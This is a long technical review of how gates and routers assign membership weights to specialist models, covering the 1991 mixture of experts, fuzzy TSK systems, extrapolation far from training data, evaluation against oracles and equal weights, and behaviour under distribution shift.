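# Learned Membership Weights: How Inputs Are Assigned to Specialist Models, and Whether the Assignment Holds on New Distributions

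## What membership weights are and how to tell whether they are right

A membership weight is a number that sets how much one model counts when several models answer the same question together. The models are called experts, or specialists, because each has trained on, or is better at, some part of the data. One may have trained on court opinions and another on chat logs. A recognisable source or kind of data like these is called a domain. A function called the gate computes the weights from the input. The word "membership" echoes fuzzy set theory, where a membership function gives each element a degree of belonging between 0 and 1. Training a gate together with its experts goes back to the mixture of experts of 1991.

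A gate learns from examples and then has to work on inputs that may come from a different distribution. It is hard to judge whether its choices are still right on those inputs, since "the right expert" can mean two different things and a gate can look good merely because it is compared with a weak baseline.

### From equal weights to a gate

Take K experts. Write fₖ(x) for the prediction of expert k on input x, and wₖ(x) for its membership weight. The combined prediction is

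f(x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) fₖ(x)

The weights are non-negative and usually sum to one, so the result is a weighted average. Each fₖ(x) may be a single number, such as tomorrow's temperature, or a list of probabilities, one for each possible label or next word.

Equal weighting gives each of the K experts a weight of 1/K on every input. It needs no data and is known to be hard to beat in forecasting. Fixed learned weights depend on each expert's past performance but not on the current input. *Extended Coopetitive Soft Gating Ensemble* (2020) uses a single exponent, η, to move between these two schemes by controlling how steeply an expert's weight falls as its error rises. At η = 0 the weights are equal, and a large η gives nearly all the weight to the expert with the smallest error.

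Input-dependent weighting computes the weights separately for each input x. *Peirce in the Machine* (Rushing, 2024) compares its formula with the fixed-weight one, and the only difference is that a constant wᵢ becomes a function Gᵢ(x). A two-point example from *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) shows the benefit. Input a always has the label 0, and input b always has the label 1. One expert has seen only a and always predicts 0, while the other has seen only b and always predicts 1, so each is perfect on the input it has seen. If the two inputs are equally common and the experts have fixed weights α and 1 − α, the combined prediction is 1 − α at both points, and the average squared error is at least 1/4 for any α. A gate that can tell a from b can give all the weight to the right expert for each input, which reduces the error to zero.

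*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which every expert is a constant. A fixed average of these experts is also a constant, but a gate that weights enough of them according to the input can approximate any continuous function. The experts contribute only fixed values, so all the variation in the output comes from the gate.

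Most gates compute a score sₖ(x) for each expert and turn the scores into weights with the softmax function, wₖ(x) = exp(sₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(x)). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Soft assignment uses all three weights, hard assignment uses only the expert with the highest weight, and top-k routing uses the k experts with the highest scores and rescales their weights to sum to 1. With k = 2, the same scores give weights of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0. Hard assignment and top-k routing save computation because an expert with zero weight need not run. A gate that uses either method is called a router.

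The weights themselves can come from several places:

- A gate trained jointly with the experts learns its scores from the same loss as they do, so specialisation and assignment develop together.
- A domain classifier learns to recognise which source an input came from, and its class probabilities serve as the weights.
- A likelihood gate gives more weight to an expert where that expert, or a density model of its training data, assigns the input a high probability.
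- A similarity gate compares an embedding of the input (a list of numbers that represents its content) with the average embedding of each expert's training examples, which *Learning to Route Among Specialized Experts for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2024) describes as the usual approach in earlier work on reusing specialised language-model modules.
- A correctness predictor estimates, for each expert separately, the probability that its answer to this input will be right.

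These methods differ in what they predict. A domain classifier predicts where an input came from, while a correctness predictor predicts which specialists will do well on it.

### Two meanings of "the right expert"

An input's home expert is the expert trained on the source of that input. Its lowest-loss expert is the expert whose prediction has the smallest loss on that input. People use "the right expert" for either one, often without saying which they mean.

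The difference between an input's home expert and its lowest-loss expert is clearest when the input comes from a source that no expert was trained on. If the experts learned from court opinions, news and computer code, a medical record has no home expert. A domain classifier will still produce weights that sum to one, but there is no correct label to compare them with. The record does have a lowest-loss expert, because any finite set of losses has a minimum. He et al. define the lowest-loss expert this way and break ties by choosing the lowest-numbered expert. That expert may still give a bad answer, since all three may do badly. Identifying it also requires the true answer, which the gate doesn't have when it chooses.

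The two meanings can also disagree on familiar sources. *Inherited Adapter Experts for Replay-Free Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) compares a router's choices on images with a selection that uses the true domain labels. Routing errors lower accuracy by at most 2.62 percentage points on any of its three benchmarks, because an expert from the wrong domain is often still correct. Sometimes it is correct where the expert from the right domain fails, so a router could in principle be more accurate than selection by true domain labels. *RouterRetriever* (2024), which routes search queries among specialised embedding models, has an oracle for each meaning. One picks the expert for the query's source dataset, and the other picks the expert that gives the best result for each query. Some of its experts do well on queries from many other datasets, but queries from the scientific dataset SciFact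 need their own expert.

"Lowest loss" also leaves open which loss to use. *RAGCompass* (Six, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses among five retrievers, the search components that fetch passages for a language model to answer from. On roughly 43% of queries, the retriever with the most relevant passages was not the one that led to the best final answer. A gate trained on relevance would therefore learn from the wrong target on those queries if the goal is answer quality.

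### What a confident mistake costs

Suppose expert A predicts 10, expert B predicts 20, and the truth is 12. The loss is the squared error.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Combined prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 19 | 49 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 12 | 0 |

If, on inputs like this one, the gate gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1 with probability p, and reverses them otherwise, its expected error is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 49, or 49 − 48p. Equal weights always give an error of 9, so the gate does better on average only if 49 − 48p < 9, which means p must exceed 5/6.

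In this example, a gate that favours the better expert, A, 80% of the time has an expected error of 10.6, which is worse than having no gate. This is because favouring A reduces error by 8 compared with equal weights, while favouring B increases it by 40. A gate can therefore be right 95% of the time on its training distribution and do much better than equal weights, then drop to 80% on new inputs and do worse, even though it still favours the better expert on most of them.

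The sharper a gate's weights, the more often it has to be right. A hard gate, which uses A alone or B alone, has to be right more than 11 times in 12, while a gate with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 needs only 7 in 12. The threshold also depends on the numbers in the example. If the truth were 10 instead of 12, the 0.9/0.1 gate would need p above 0.7 rather than 5/6. In general, weights should be only as sharp as the gate is reliable, and a distribution shift can make the gate less reliable without making its weights less sharp.

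When experts output probabilities and are scored by log loss, the blend's loss exceeds expert k's loss by at most log(1/wₖ), where wₖ is the weight on expert k. This is because the blend gives the true answer at least wₖ times the probability that expert k gives it. If the best expert has a weight of 0.5, the blend's loss is at most 0.69 higher than that expert's. At a weight of 0.01 the difference is at most 4.6, and at zero it has no upper limit. *Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging* (2025) has a guarantee of this form. Its weights are the probabilities that each model is the right one for the input. On average, the resulting blend performs as well as any rule that picks one model per input, up to a term that depends on the weight given to the model picked.

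If two perfect experts cover sources that do not overlap, equal weights lose the full 0.69 on every input. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2026) proves that no other fixed weights do better on the worse-served source.

### The four comparisons of a fair test

A fair test freezes the experts' parameters and varies only how the experts are combined. Otherwise, a gain might come from better experts rather than a better gate. The test needs four results on these frozen experts.

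Comparing the learned gate with equal weighting shows whether learning the weights helped at all. The second baseline uses the expert with the best average performance on every input, which shows whether using more than one expert helped. Both baselines are necessary because a gate could beat equal weighting just by sending every input to one strong expert, and could beat the best single expert just by averaging. The gate can also be compared with an oracle, a hypothetical selector that uses the correct answers to pick the expert with the lowest loss on each input. The difference in performance between the gate and the oracle is the oracle gap.

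Researchers who choose among algorithms rather than models use the same two reference points under other names. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018) calls them the single best solver and the virtual best solver, and rates a selector by the fraction of the performance gap between them that it closes.

Fixed learned weights provide a useful fifth result because they separate the benefit of learning the weights from the benefit of adapting them to each input. *Adaptive Sequence Modeling for Progressive Emergency Medical Service Protocol Prediction* (2026) makes an unusually careful comparison of equal, fixed learned and gated weights, using identical inputs for all three and the same fitting data and optimiser for both learned versions. Gating added about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy over fixed learned weights at each of the last two of six stages.

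The retriever experiment by Six and colleagues contains all five. Its scores are answer F1, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Way of combining five retrievers | Answer F1 |
|---|---|
| Best single retriever | 0.278 |
| Rank fusion, every retriever counting equally | 0.300 |
| Fixed learned weights | 0.320 |
| Three gates that read only the query | 0.261 to 0.280 |
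| RAGCompass, a gate that reads the retrieved passages | 0.355 |
| Oracle | 0.751 |

The strongest query-only gate performs about as well as the best single retriever but clearly worse than equal weighting. These gates sent most queries to very few retrievers, and one sent nearly all queries to a retriever that was not the best on the test questions. RAGCompass beats every baseline but closes only about 16% of the gap between the best single retriever and the oracle. The table covers only queries on which the top two retrievers differ noticeably. RAGCompass's gain over the best single retriever is 7.7 points on those queries but only 2.3 over all queries.

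The best single expert is a less stable baseline than it looks. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran fourteen language models on the same 294 questions, and five different models came out best depending on the scoring variant and the language. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, choose their baseline after seeing the results. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, point out that ordinary significance tests are invalid when researchers use the same examples to choose the baseline and to evaluate it, and they offer wider intervals that account for the choice.

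A gate may be unable to close even a large oracle gap. Shihab and colleagues add an intermediate reference point, the best possible gate that uses only information available before the choice, such as the prompt. This gate can never do worse than the best single expert or better than the oracle, but a gate trained on finite data can do worse than even the best single expert. With eight language models on four benchmarks, their oracle led the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points, and the best deployable router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of that lead.

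An oracle gap can also arise by chance. If five copies of one model are each right at random half the time, every copy scores 50%, but at least one is right on 31 inputs out of 32, so the oracle scores 97% even though there is no specialisation for a gate to find. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) found a similar effect in five training runs of the same vision-language model, where a statistical model without specialisation reproduced 0.096 of an estimated oracle gap of 0.113. That result should not be generalised to every pool. When *The Routing Plateau* (2026) replaced single answers from nine different language models with the majority verdict over ten, the oracle score changed little.

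A gate that blends experts can have a lower error than the oracle, which is a limit only for gates that select one expert. In the example with A and B, the oracle picks A and has an error of 4, while the 0.8/0.2 blend has none. He and colleagues prove the general result that where a mixture of two experts beats even the better expert at each point, hard assignment has an error that no amount of training data removes.

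### Agreement with the oracle is not the same as low loss

How often a gate picks the oracle's expert can be a misleading measure of its quality, because it counts every disagreement equally, whether the disagreement adds a lot of loss or none. Suppose two hard gates each assign the same 100 inputs. The first agrees with the oracle on 90, but on each of the other 10 it uses B where A was better, which adds 60 to the loss, as in the table above. Its average extra loss is 6. The second agrees on only 60, but its 40 disagreements are near-ties that add 1 each, so its average extra loss is 0.4.

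Near-ties are common. In tests by Six et al., the two best retrievers were within 0.05 F1 of each other on two thirds of queries, and no retriever led to a correct answer on a further 14.7%. Even on the queries where the choice mattered, RAGCompass matched the oracle only 32.2% of the time, but 63.2% of the choices that differed from the oracle's still beat the best single retriever. He et al. explain this geometrically. Near the border between the regions where two experts lead, a small change in the input or in either expert can flip the oracle's label while barely changing the loss. They therefore define one measure of assignment over the whole input space and another that excludes a strip along the borders.

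The distinction between agreement and final loss matters for training as well as for grading. In *No Panacea in Planning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained selectors to choose among route-planning algorithms for teams of moving agents. They scored the selectors on both selection accuracy and distance from the oracle, and found that one training loss could not serve every objective. Agreement is mainly a diagnostic, because final loss is what a user experiences.

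### Three ways the distribution can change

A new distribution means test inputs from a source, or a mixture of sources, that the gate did not train on. The mildest case is a change in the proportions of known sources. If source k produces inputs with density pₖ(x) and makes up a share λₖ of the data, the overall density is Σₖ λₖ pₖ(x). Only the shares λₖ change, so every input still comes from a source that has its own expert.

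A gate can still go wrong when the mix of sources changes, because it learns each source's share of the training data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from source k is proportional to λₖ pₖ(x), where λₖ is the source's share and pₖ(x) is the density of x under that source. Take an input twice as likely under source B as under source A. If A supplied 90% of the training data and B the rest, the gate should give A's expert a weight of 0.82. If A supplies only 10% of the test data, the correct weight is 0.05. The shares matter little where sources hardly overlap, and the error is largest for inputs that could plausibly have come from more than one source. Hoffman and colleagues prove that a single set of density-based weights can keep the loss low for every mixture of the known sources, provided that inputs relate to outputs in the same way in all of them. Cortes and colleagues prove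 that a gate with a worst-case guarantee exists for generative models. Both results apply to gates built for the worst mixture, not to gates trained in the ordinary way on one mixture.

A new source is harder because it has no expert of its own and its inputs may lie where the gate has no training examples. Hoffman and colleagues extend their bound to such targets, but it loosens as the target moves away from every mixture of known sources. Six and colleagues tested this case by holding one question-answering dataset, with its documents, out of training. RAGCompass kept all of its gain over the best single retriever on one held-out dataset, 84% of it on another and about half on a third. On the fourth, it had almost no gain even when the dataset was included in training. The query-only gates never beat the best single retriever on held-out data, but they had not really beaten it on familiar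 data either, so the shift does not explain their failure.

In the remaining case, the relation between inputs and labels changes. Hoffman and colleagues give a picture of a dog as an example of a stable relation, since it shows a dog in any collection. But the same product review may go with four stars on one site and three on another, and the same symptoms may call for a different treatment after the guidelines change. The lowest-loss expert may then change even though the home expert stays the same. Six and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced only the language model that writes the answers and kept the questions and passages the same. A different retriever became the best single choice, and RAGCompass kept 71% of its advantage.

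A gate that reads only the input cannot adjust to a change in the correct output for the same input. If models A and B still predict 10 and 20 but the true value moves from 12 to 18, the gate keeps its learned weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and its squared error rises from 1 to 49. Equal weights give a squared error of 9 both before and after the change.

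## A gate trained together with its experts: the 1991 mixture of experts

A single neural network trained on several different subtasks tends to learn slowly, because the adjustments that help with one subtask undo some of what the network has learned about another. Dividing the work among small networks avoids this interference, but something has to assign each case to a network. In an earlier system by Hampshire and Waibel, a person had to specify the division before training. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) removed that requirement in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* by training the experts and the gate together on the same loss, so the system learned the division of the data during training.

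Every expert in their system is a small network that receives the same input. The gate is another network that outputs one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Most of the difficulty was in finding the right loss.

### Three ways to score the experts

The obvious loss is the squared error of the blended prediction, (y − Σₖ wₖ fₖ)². Suppose experts A and B predict 11 and 14, the gate weights them equally, and the truth is 12. The blend is 12.5, which is too high, so gradient descent lowers both predictions, moving A's further from the truth. Jacobs and colleagues explain that under this loss each expert learns to cancel the error left by the others. The experts therefore cooperate closely, and the system tends to use many of them on every case.

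They therefore treated the weights as the probabilities of picking each expert at random and considered the expected error, Σₖ wₖ (y − fₖ)². Now each expert has to produce the whole answer, so A moves up towards 12 and B moves down towards it. Each move is proportional to the expert's weight times its error. With equal weights, B moves twice as fast as A because it is twice as far off. Early in training, the expert that fits a case worst therefore changes the most in response to it, which works against specialisation.

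The loss they used in their experiments corrects this:

E = −log Σₖ wₖ(x) exp(−½ ‖y − fₖ(x)‖²)

Apart from a constant, this is the negative log-likelihood of a mixture of Gaussians. The mixture picks expert k with probability wₖ(x), then draws the answer y from a Gaussian with mean fₖ(x) and variance 1. The likelihood of y is Σₖ wₖ(x) pₖ(y|x), where pₖ(y|x) is the density of expert k's Gaussian.

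### How the data get divided

Bayes' rule gives the probability that expert k produced the answer, once the answer is known:

hₖ = wₖ(x) pₖ(y|x) / Σⱼ wⱼ(x) pⱼ(y|x)

This is the expert's posterior responsibility for the case. The weight wₖ is the same probability before the answer is known. In the example, A's error of 1 and B's error of 2 give densities in the ratio 0.61 to 0.14, so equal weights of 0.5 become responsibilities of 0.82 for A and 0.18 for B.

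Responsibilities determine how both the experts and the gate are updated. Gradient descent moves expert k's prediction in proportion to hₖ(y − fₖ). A's move is proportional to 0.82 × 1 = 0.82 and B's to 0.18 × 2 = 0.36, so the better expert learns faster. Raising the gate's score sₖ increases wₖ at the rate wₖ(1 − wₖ) and reduces every other weight wⱼ at the rate wⱼwₖ. With these rates, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to sₖ simplifies to hₖ − wₖ. A's score therefore rises in proportion to 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32, and B's falls by the same amount.

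Specialisation develops from these two rules as follows:

1. The gate starts with equal weights, and the experts differ only in their random starting parameters.
2. On some group of inputs, one expert happens to fit slightly better, so its responsibility there exceeds its weight.
3. That expert gets most of the gradient from those inputs and improves on them, while the other experts barely change in response to them.
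4. The gate raises the expert's weight on those inputs and, because its scores vary smoothly with x, on similar inputs too.
5. The higher weight increases the expert's responsibility the next time these inputs appear, and the cycle repeats.

The random differences in step 1 are necessary. If all experts were identical, every hₖ would equal wₖ, the gate's gradient would be zero, and the experts would all receive the same updates.

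At test time the answer y is unknown, so the system has to replace the responsibility hₖ with wₖ, which is in effect the gate's prediction of hₖ from the input alone. If the gate's scores are linear in x, training converges to a point where hₖ − wₖ and (hₖ − wₖ)x both sum to zero over the training examples. These conditions involve only training inputs, so the gate's behavior on other inputs is a by-product of the functional form of its scores.

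### What the vowel experiments found

Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 75 speakers saying words such as "heed" and "hid". The task was to classify four vowels by their first and second formants, which are resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. The vowels form two pairs, with a lot of overlap within each pair. Each expert could draw only one straight line between classes. The researchers compared the mixtures with ordinary networks that had 6 or 12 hidden units and roughly as many parameters. They trained every system on 50 speakers until it reached the same squared error, then tested it on the other 25.

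| System | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Average passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 experts | 88% | 90% | 1,124 |
| 8 experts | 88% | 90% | 1,083 |
| Single network, 6 hidden units | 88% | 90% | 2,209 |
| Single network, 12 hidden units | 88% | 90% | 2,435 |

The mixtures learned in about half as many passes but were no more accurate. All systems got the same score because small changes in the class boundaries did not change which examples the systems misclassified. Accuracy was higher on the test speakers because their vowels were easier to classify. In a typical run, all the experts first moved towards the single line that works best for all four vowels. Then small differences in the errors they received made them diverge, and one expert specialised in one pair of vowels while two others shared the second pair.

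Accuracy did improve on a harder version of the task. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) used ten vowels from the same 75 speakers and varied the gate's inputs. Except in the formants-only condition, the experts received the formants and the gate received only information about the speaker. A single network received all of this information at once. Most tests held out ten speakers at a time.

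| Information for the gate | Mixture, error on new speakers | Single network, error on new speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Formants only | 15.1% | 23.3% |
| Whether the speaker is a man, woman or child | 13.5% | 18.4% |
| The speaker's lowest and highest formants | 12.8% | 16.2% |
| Both category and formant range | 6.2% | 16.1% |
| The speaker's identity | 6.4% | not tested |

The gate's input also determined how the data split among the experts. When the gate received only formants, it grouped vowels by tongue position, and one expert always handled all four front vowels. When it received speaker identities, it grouped speakers instead. In one typical mixture, one expert took 84% of the men and another took 87% of the children, although the gate had no information about sex or age.

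The identity gate is an early example of a gate that fails on a new source. It has no input for a speaker who was not in the training data, so Nowlan and Hinton had to use three labelled utterances from each new speaker to choose an expert. A gate that takes the speaker's category and formant range as input needs no such labels, because those features describe old and new speakers in the same terms. Its error was 5.6% on training speakers and 6.2% on new ones. The shift was mild, though, because each test group contained men, women and children in roughly the usual proportions. The large gain from combining category with range also came partly from a staged training procedure that would be hard to apply to the single network.

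Neither vowel study compared its gate with equal weights or with the best single expert. The studies show that a mixture can beat one network of a different design, but not how much of the gain came from the gate.

### Why one expert can take everything

The cycle that creates specialists can also leave some experts unused, a problem called expert collapse. Suppose that early in training, A has an error of 1 on every input and B has an error of 2. With equal weights, B's responsibility is 18%. Once the gate gives A a weight of 0.8, B's responsibility is 5%, and at 0.95 it is 1%. B's share of the gradient shrinks with its responsibility, so B stops learning, even if it could have become the better expert on some of the inputs.

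Some loss of experts is harmless. In every vowel simulation with 4 or 8 experts, Jacobs and colleagues found that only 2 or 3 had any noticeable weight, and those were enough for the task. Nowlan and Hinton credit the loss of unused experts for part of their mixtures' good results on new speakers, since the final systems often effectively used less than half of their original parameters. Losing experts is harmful when one expert takes over data that several could have handled better. A common remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss when experts get unequal shares of the data, and the routers inside large language models often rely on such penalties.

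Joint training also complicates the comparison with equal weights. An expert that has learned from only a few inputs may give arbitrary answers on the rest, so averaging all the experts of a trained mixture would be an unfairly weak baseline. Training new experts under equal weights is fairer, but then the two systems differ in their experts as well as their weights.

### Membership functions in fuzzy systems

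In fuzzy control, engineers had been blending simple models with input-dependent weights, which come from membership functions. A Takagi-Sugeno-Kang system consists of rules that each pair a vague condition with a formula. For electricity demand, one rule might be "if the temperature x is low, demand is 50 − 2x" and another "if the temperature is high, demand is 10 + x". If the membership functions are bell curves with a width of 10, centred on 0 °C for "low" and 30 °C for "high", then 12 °C has a grade of 0.49 for "low" and 0.20 for "high".

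When a rule has several conditions, the system multiplies their grades to get the rule's firing level. It then divides each firing level by the sum of all of them to get the rule's weight. At 12 °C the two rules have weights of 0.71 and 0.29, and the weighted average of their predictions, 26 and 22, is 24.8.

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks*, set out when this is exactly a mixture of experts. The membership functions must be Gaussian, "and" must mean multiplication, and each rule's formula must match the corresponding expert. The gate's score for expert k must be

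sₖ(x) = −Σᵢ (xᵢ − cₖᵢ)² / (2σₖᵢ²)

where cₖᵢ and σₖᵢ are the centre and width of the rule's membership function for input i. The exponential of this sum is the product of the membership grades, so the softmax gives the same weights as dividing by the total firing level. The equivalence covers the formula for the output but not the training. A fuzzy system that fits its blended output has cooperating rules, whereas the 1991 loss makes experts compete, so the two methods can produce different rules from the same data.

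Membership grades contain some information that the final weights don't. In this example, a temperature of −60 °C has a grade of almost zero for both "low" and "high", which suggests that neither rule was meant for it. The weights don't show this, because dividing by the total makes them sum to one however small the grades were.

Xu, Jordan and Hinton proposed a closely related gate in *An Alternative Model for Mixtures of Experts*. They gave each expert a Gaussian density Pₖ(x), which describes where its inputs lie, and a prior share αₖ. The gate again computes each weight by Bayes' rule, wₖ(x) = αₖPₖ(x) / Σⱼ αⱼPⱼ(x). A wider density has a lower peak, whereas a fuzzy membership function always peaks at 1.

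The change was meant to speed up training. The standard method alternates between computing responsibilities and refitting the experts and the gate to them. A softmax gate has no exact formula for the refit, so it needs an inner loop of approximations. With Gaussian densities, the new share αₖ is the average responsibility of expert k, and the new centre is the average input weighted by those responsibilities. In a simulation with two experts, this took about a quarter of the computation that the softmax gate needed.

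Xu and colleagues also used the gate to combine two classifiers that were already trained and kept frozen. On test data, the classifiers were 89.2% and 92.7% accurate, and the combination was 99.0% accurate. They gave no result for combining the classifiers with equal weights.

### What a gate does far from its training data

Softmax and Gaussian gates can agree closely on the training data and still make opposite choices elsewhere. Suppose a softmax gate with two experts and a single input x is trained on inputs between −1 and 1, and gives the right-hand expert a weight of sigmoid(2x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). That weight is 0.88 at x = 1, the edge of the training data, and 0.99995 at x = 5, where there were no training examples. Because the score 2x is linear, the weight keeps getting closer to 0 or 1 as x moves further outside the training range.

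This softmax gate is identical to a Gaussian gate with equal priors, centres at −1 and +1, and a width of 1 for both experts. Because the widths are equal, the squared terms in the two scores cancel, leaving a difference of 2x. Nguyen and Chamroukhi (2017), in *An Introduction to the Practical and Theoretical Aspects of Mixture-of-Experts Modeling*, note that the two families of gates are equivalent under restrictions like this one.

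The table shows the weight on the right-hand expert when the width of the right-hand Gaussian increases to 2 and everything else stays the same.

| Input x | Both widths 1 | Left width 1, right width 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.000006 | 0.997 |
| −4 | 0.0003 | 0.66 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | above 0.99999 |

Between −1 and 1, the two gates differ by at most about 0.13. At x = −6, the gate with equal widths gives almost all the weight to the left-hand expert, which is nearer. The gate with unequal widths gives 0.997 to the right-hand expert, although its centre is 7 units away and the other's is only 5. Both densities are tiny at −6, but the narrower left-hand one has fallen much faster, so normalisation gives the right-hand expert nearly all the weight. With unequal widths, the left-hand expert has the larger weight only between about −3.6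 and 0.2, and the right-hand expert has it on both sides of that interval.

Fuzzy membership functions have the same problem. If wider curves don't have lower peaks, as they do with densities, the weight on the farther expert at −6 is 0.998. Engineers who work with local model networks, which blend simple models using normalised Gaussians, know this as a side effect of normalisation.

Normalisation also helps far from the data. Heimes and van Heuveln (2002), in *The normalized radial basis function neural network*, report that it improves extrapolation in networks built from bell-shaped units. This is compatible with the example, because without normalisation both weights at −6 would be close to zero, and so would the prediction, whatever the experts predicted. Normalisation keeps the output at the level of some expert's prediction, but it doesn't ensure that the expert is suitable.

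With more than two experts, a softmax gate can give nearly all the weight on new inputs to an expert that had almost none during training. Suppose three experts have scores 0, 2x and 5x − 20. On training inputs between −1 and 1, the third expert's score is never above −15, so its weight is negligible and it learns almost nothing. Above x = 6.7 it has the highest score, and at x = 10 its weight is 0.99995. In general, far from the training inputs in any direction, a linear gate gives nearly all the weight to the expert whose score rises most steeply in that direction.

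The theorems on how well gated mixtures can approximate continuous functions do not rule out any of this. The version for linear experts that Nguyen and Chamroukhi describe holds only on a compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs and does not constrain the mixture outside that set.

Changing the gate's architecture could limit how extreme its scores become. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that adding a single layer norm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, changes how infinitely wide neural networks extrapolate. Their theory covers networks in general rather than gates. Even if it applied to gates, stable scores could still be wrong or extreme. With two experts, a gap of 10 between the scores gives the higher-scoring expert a weight of 0.99995.

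### Which borders a gate can draw

Even on familiar inputs, a gate can match the regions where each expert is best only if its borders can take the right shape. Linear scores produce straight borders, while quadratic scores can produce curved ones. He and colleagues give the example of a disc in which one expert is best near the centre and another in the surrounding ring. A softmax gate with linear scores always misassigns some of the disc, even well away from the border, while a gate with quadratic scores can make that error very small.

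They also simulated three kinds of border and measured the average squared distance between the estimated and true weights. The figures below are for the larger sample of each kind, which had 400 examples for the straight and quadratic borders and 1,000 for the irregular ones.

| Gate | Straight borders | Quadratic borders | Irregular borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear scores | 0.004 | 0.027 | 0.322 |
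| Quadratic scores | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.339 |
| Gaussian kernels on a grid | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.266 |

The most flexible gate, which interpolates between local weights on a grid, did best on irregular borders but had five times the error of the linear gate on straight ones. Flexibility also affects extrapolation. A Gaussian gate with unequal widths has quadratic scores, and the quadratic term that allows a curved border also sends x = −6 to the farther expert.

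Which expert is best becomes unstable near a border, and this matters more for a top-k router than for a soft gate because the router can switch abruptly from one set of experts to another. To prove their guarantee for top-k routing, He and colleagues therefore assume that inputs do not concentrate near any straight border. This assumption may hold for the training distribution but fail for a new one, for instance if a new source consists mostly of cases halfway between two old ones.

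More experts also make the gate harder to learn. In these bounds, the error from estimating the gate grows slightly faster than the number of experts times the number of input features, divided by the number of training examples. Extra experts are worthwhile only if dividing the data more finely reduces the error by more than this increase.

All these bounds are averages over the distribution that produced the training inputs. On a new distribution with the same correct answers, the average squared error can grow by a factor of at most C if no input becomes more than C times as common. For example, when two sources change from 90% and 10% of the data to 10% and 90%, C is at most 9. The error on inputs that never occurred in training has no such limit.

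Suppose each of two experts has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on its own half of the inputs and 1 on the other half, and the total error is the sum of the mean squared errors on the two halves. A perfect gate has a total error of 0.02. In the same paper, He and colleagues prove that no fixed weights can get below about 0.20, and equal weights give at most 0.61. But a gate that sends every input to the wrong expert has a total error of 2, so a complete reversal after a shift increases the error by far more than the gate could ever have reduced it.

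### Averaging over several gates

One way to guard against a badly fitted gate is to train several and average their weights. Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, tested this with up to 32 gates and 2 to 32 experts, all trained together, on two image-classification tasks and two tasks of predicting numbers from tables.

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the earlier example, experts A and B predict 10 and 20, and the truth is 12. A gate that gives A a weight of 0.9 predicts 11, for a squared error of 1. Another gate gives A a weight of 0.6 and predicts 14, for a squared error of 4. Averaging the two weights gives 0.75, which leads to a prediction of 12.5 and a squared error of 0.25. In general, the squared error of the averaged gate equals the average squared error of the individual gates minus a term for how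 much their predictions differ.

Extra gates reduced the loss on three of the four tasks, by about 10% at best compared with one gate, and going beyond 16 gates brought little improvement. The gates became more diverse without becoming individually worse, but the experts became less accurate, which cancelled part of the benefit. On the remaining task, recognising digits in photographs, one gate improved the result by 20% over equal weights, and further gates brought no consistent gain. Equal weights were worse than a learned gate on all four tasks. Veselý and Jitaru split each dataset at random into training and validation data, so these results apply to inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

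Averaging could matter more on unfamiliar inputs, where gates that fit the training data equally well can disagree almost completely. At x = −6, the two gates in the earlier table assign weights of 0.000006 and 0.997 to the right-hand expert. The ordinary average of these weights is 0.50, so both experts count equally. The geometric average, rescaled so that the two experts' weights sum to one, is 0.04, because one gate's near-zero weight outweighs the other gate's high weight. Veselý and Jitaru found that the ordinary average did better on three of their four tasks, but they were not testing extrapolation.

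A Bayesian gate takes the same idea further by averaging over every plausible setting of its parameters. It starts with a prior distribution over the parameters and updates it with the training data. The prior matters most when data are scarce or when a border separates the training examples perfectly. In the second case, maximum-likelihood fitting would keep making the gate steeper without limit.

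Suppose the slope in sigmoid(2x) is uncertain after training and follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Averaging over the possible slopes lowers the weight at x = 1 only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.84. At x = 5 the weight falls from 0.99995 to 0.97, and it never exceeds 0.977, the probability that the slope is positive, for any x. Under log loss, the blend's maximum excess loss over the left-hand expert at x = 5 falls from 10 to 3.5. The guarantee for *Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging* includes a similar penalty.

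This protection depends on the plausible gates disagreeing. If the data had given a slope of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, nearly every plausible gate would favour the right-hand expert at x = 5, and the averaged weight would be above 0.999, even with no training examples nearby.

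## Epidemic and economic forecasts: when equal weights beat learned ones

Forecasters were combining predictions long before the mixture of experts, and they have often found that a plain average of several forecasts predicts better than a weighted average whose weights are learned from past errors. The economists Stock and Watson found this when forecasting output growth in seven developed countries, and in 2004 they named it the forecast combination puzzle. It is puzzling because a fitting procedure can choose equal weights, so with enough data the fitted weights should do at least as well.

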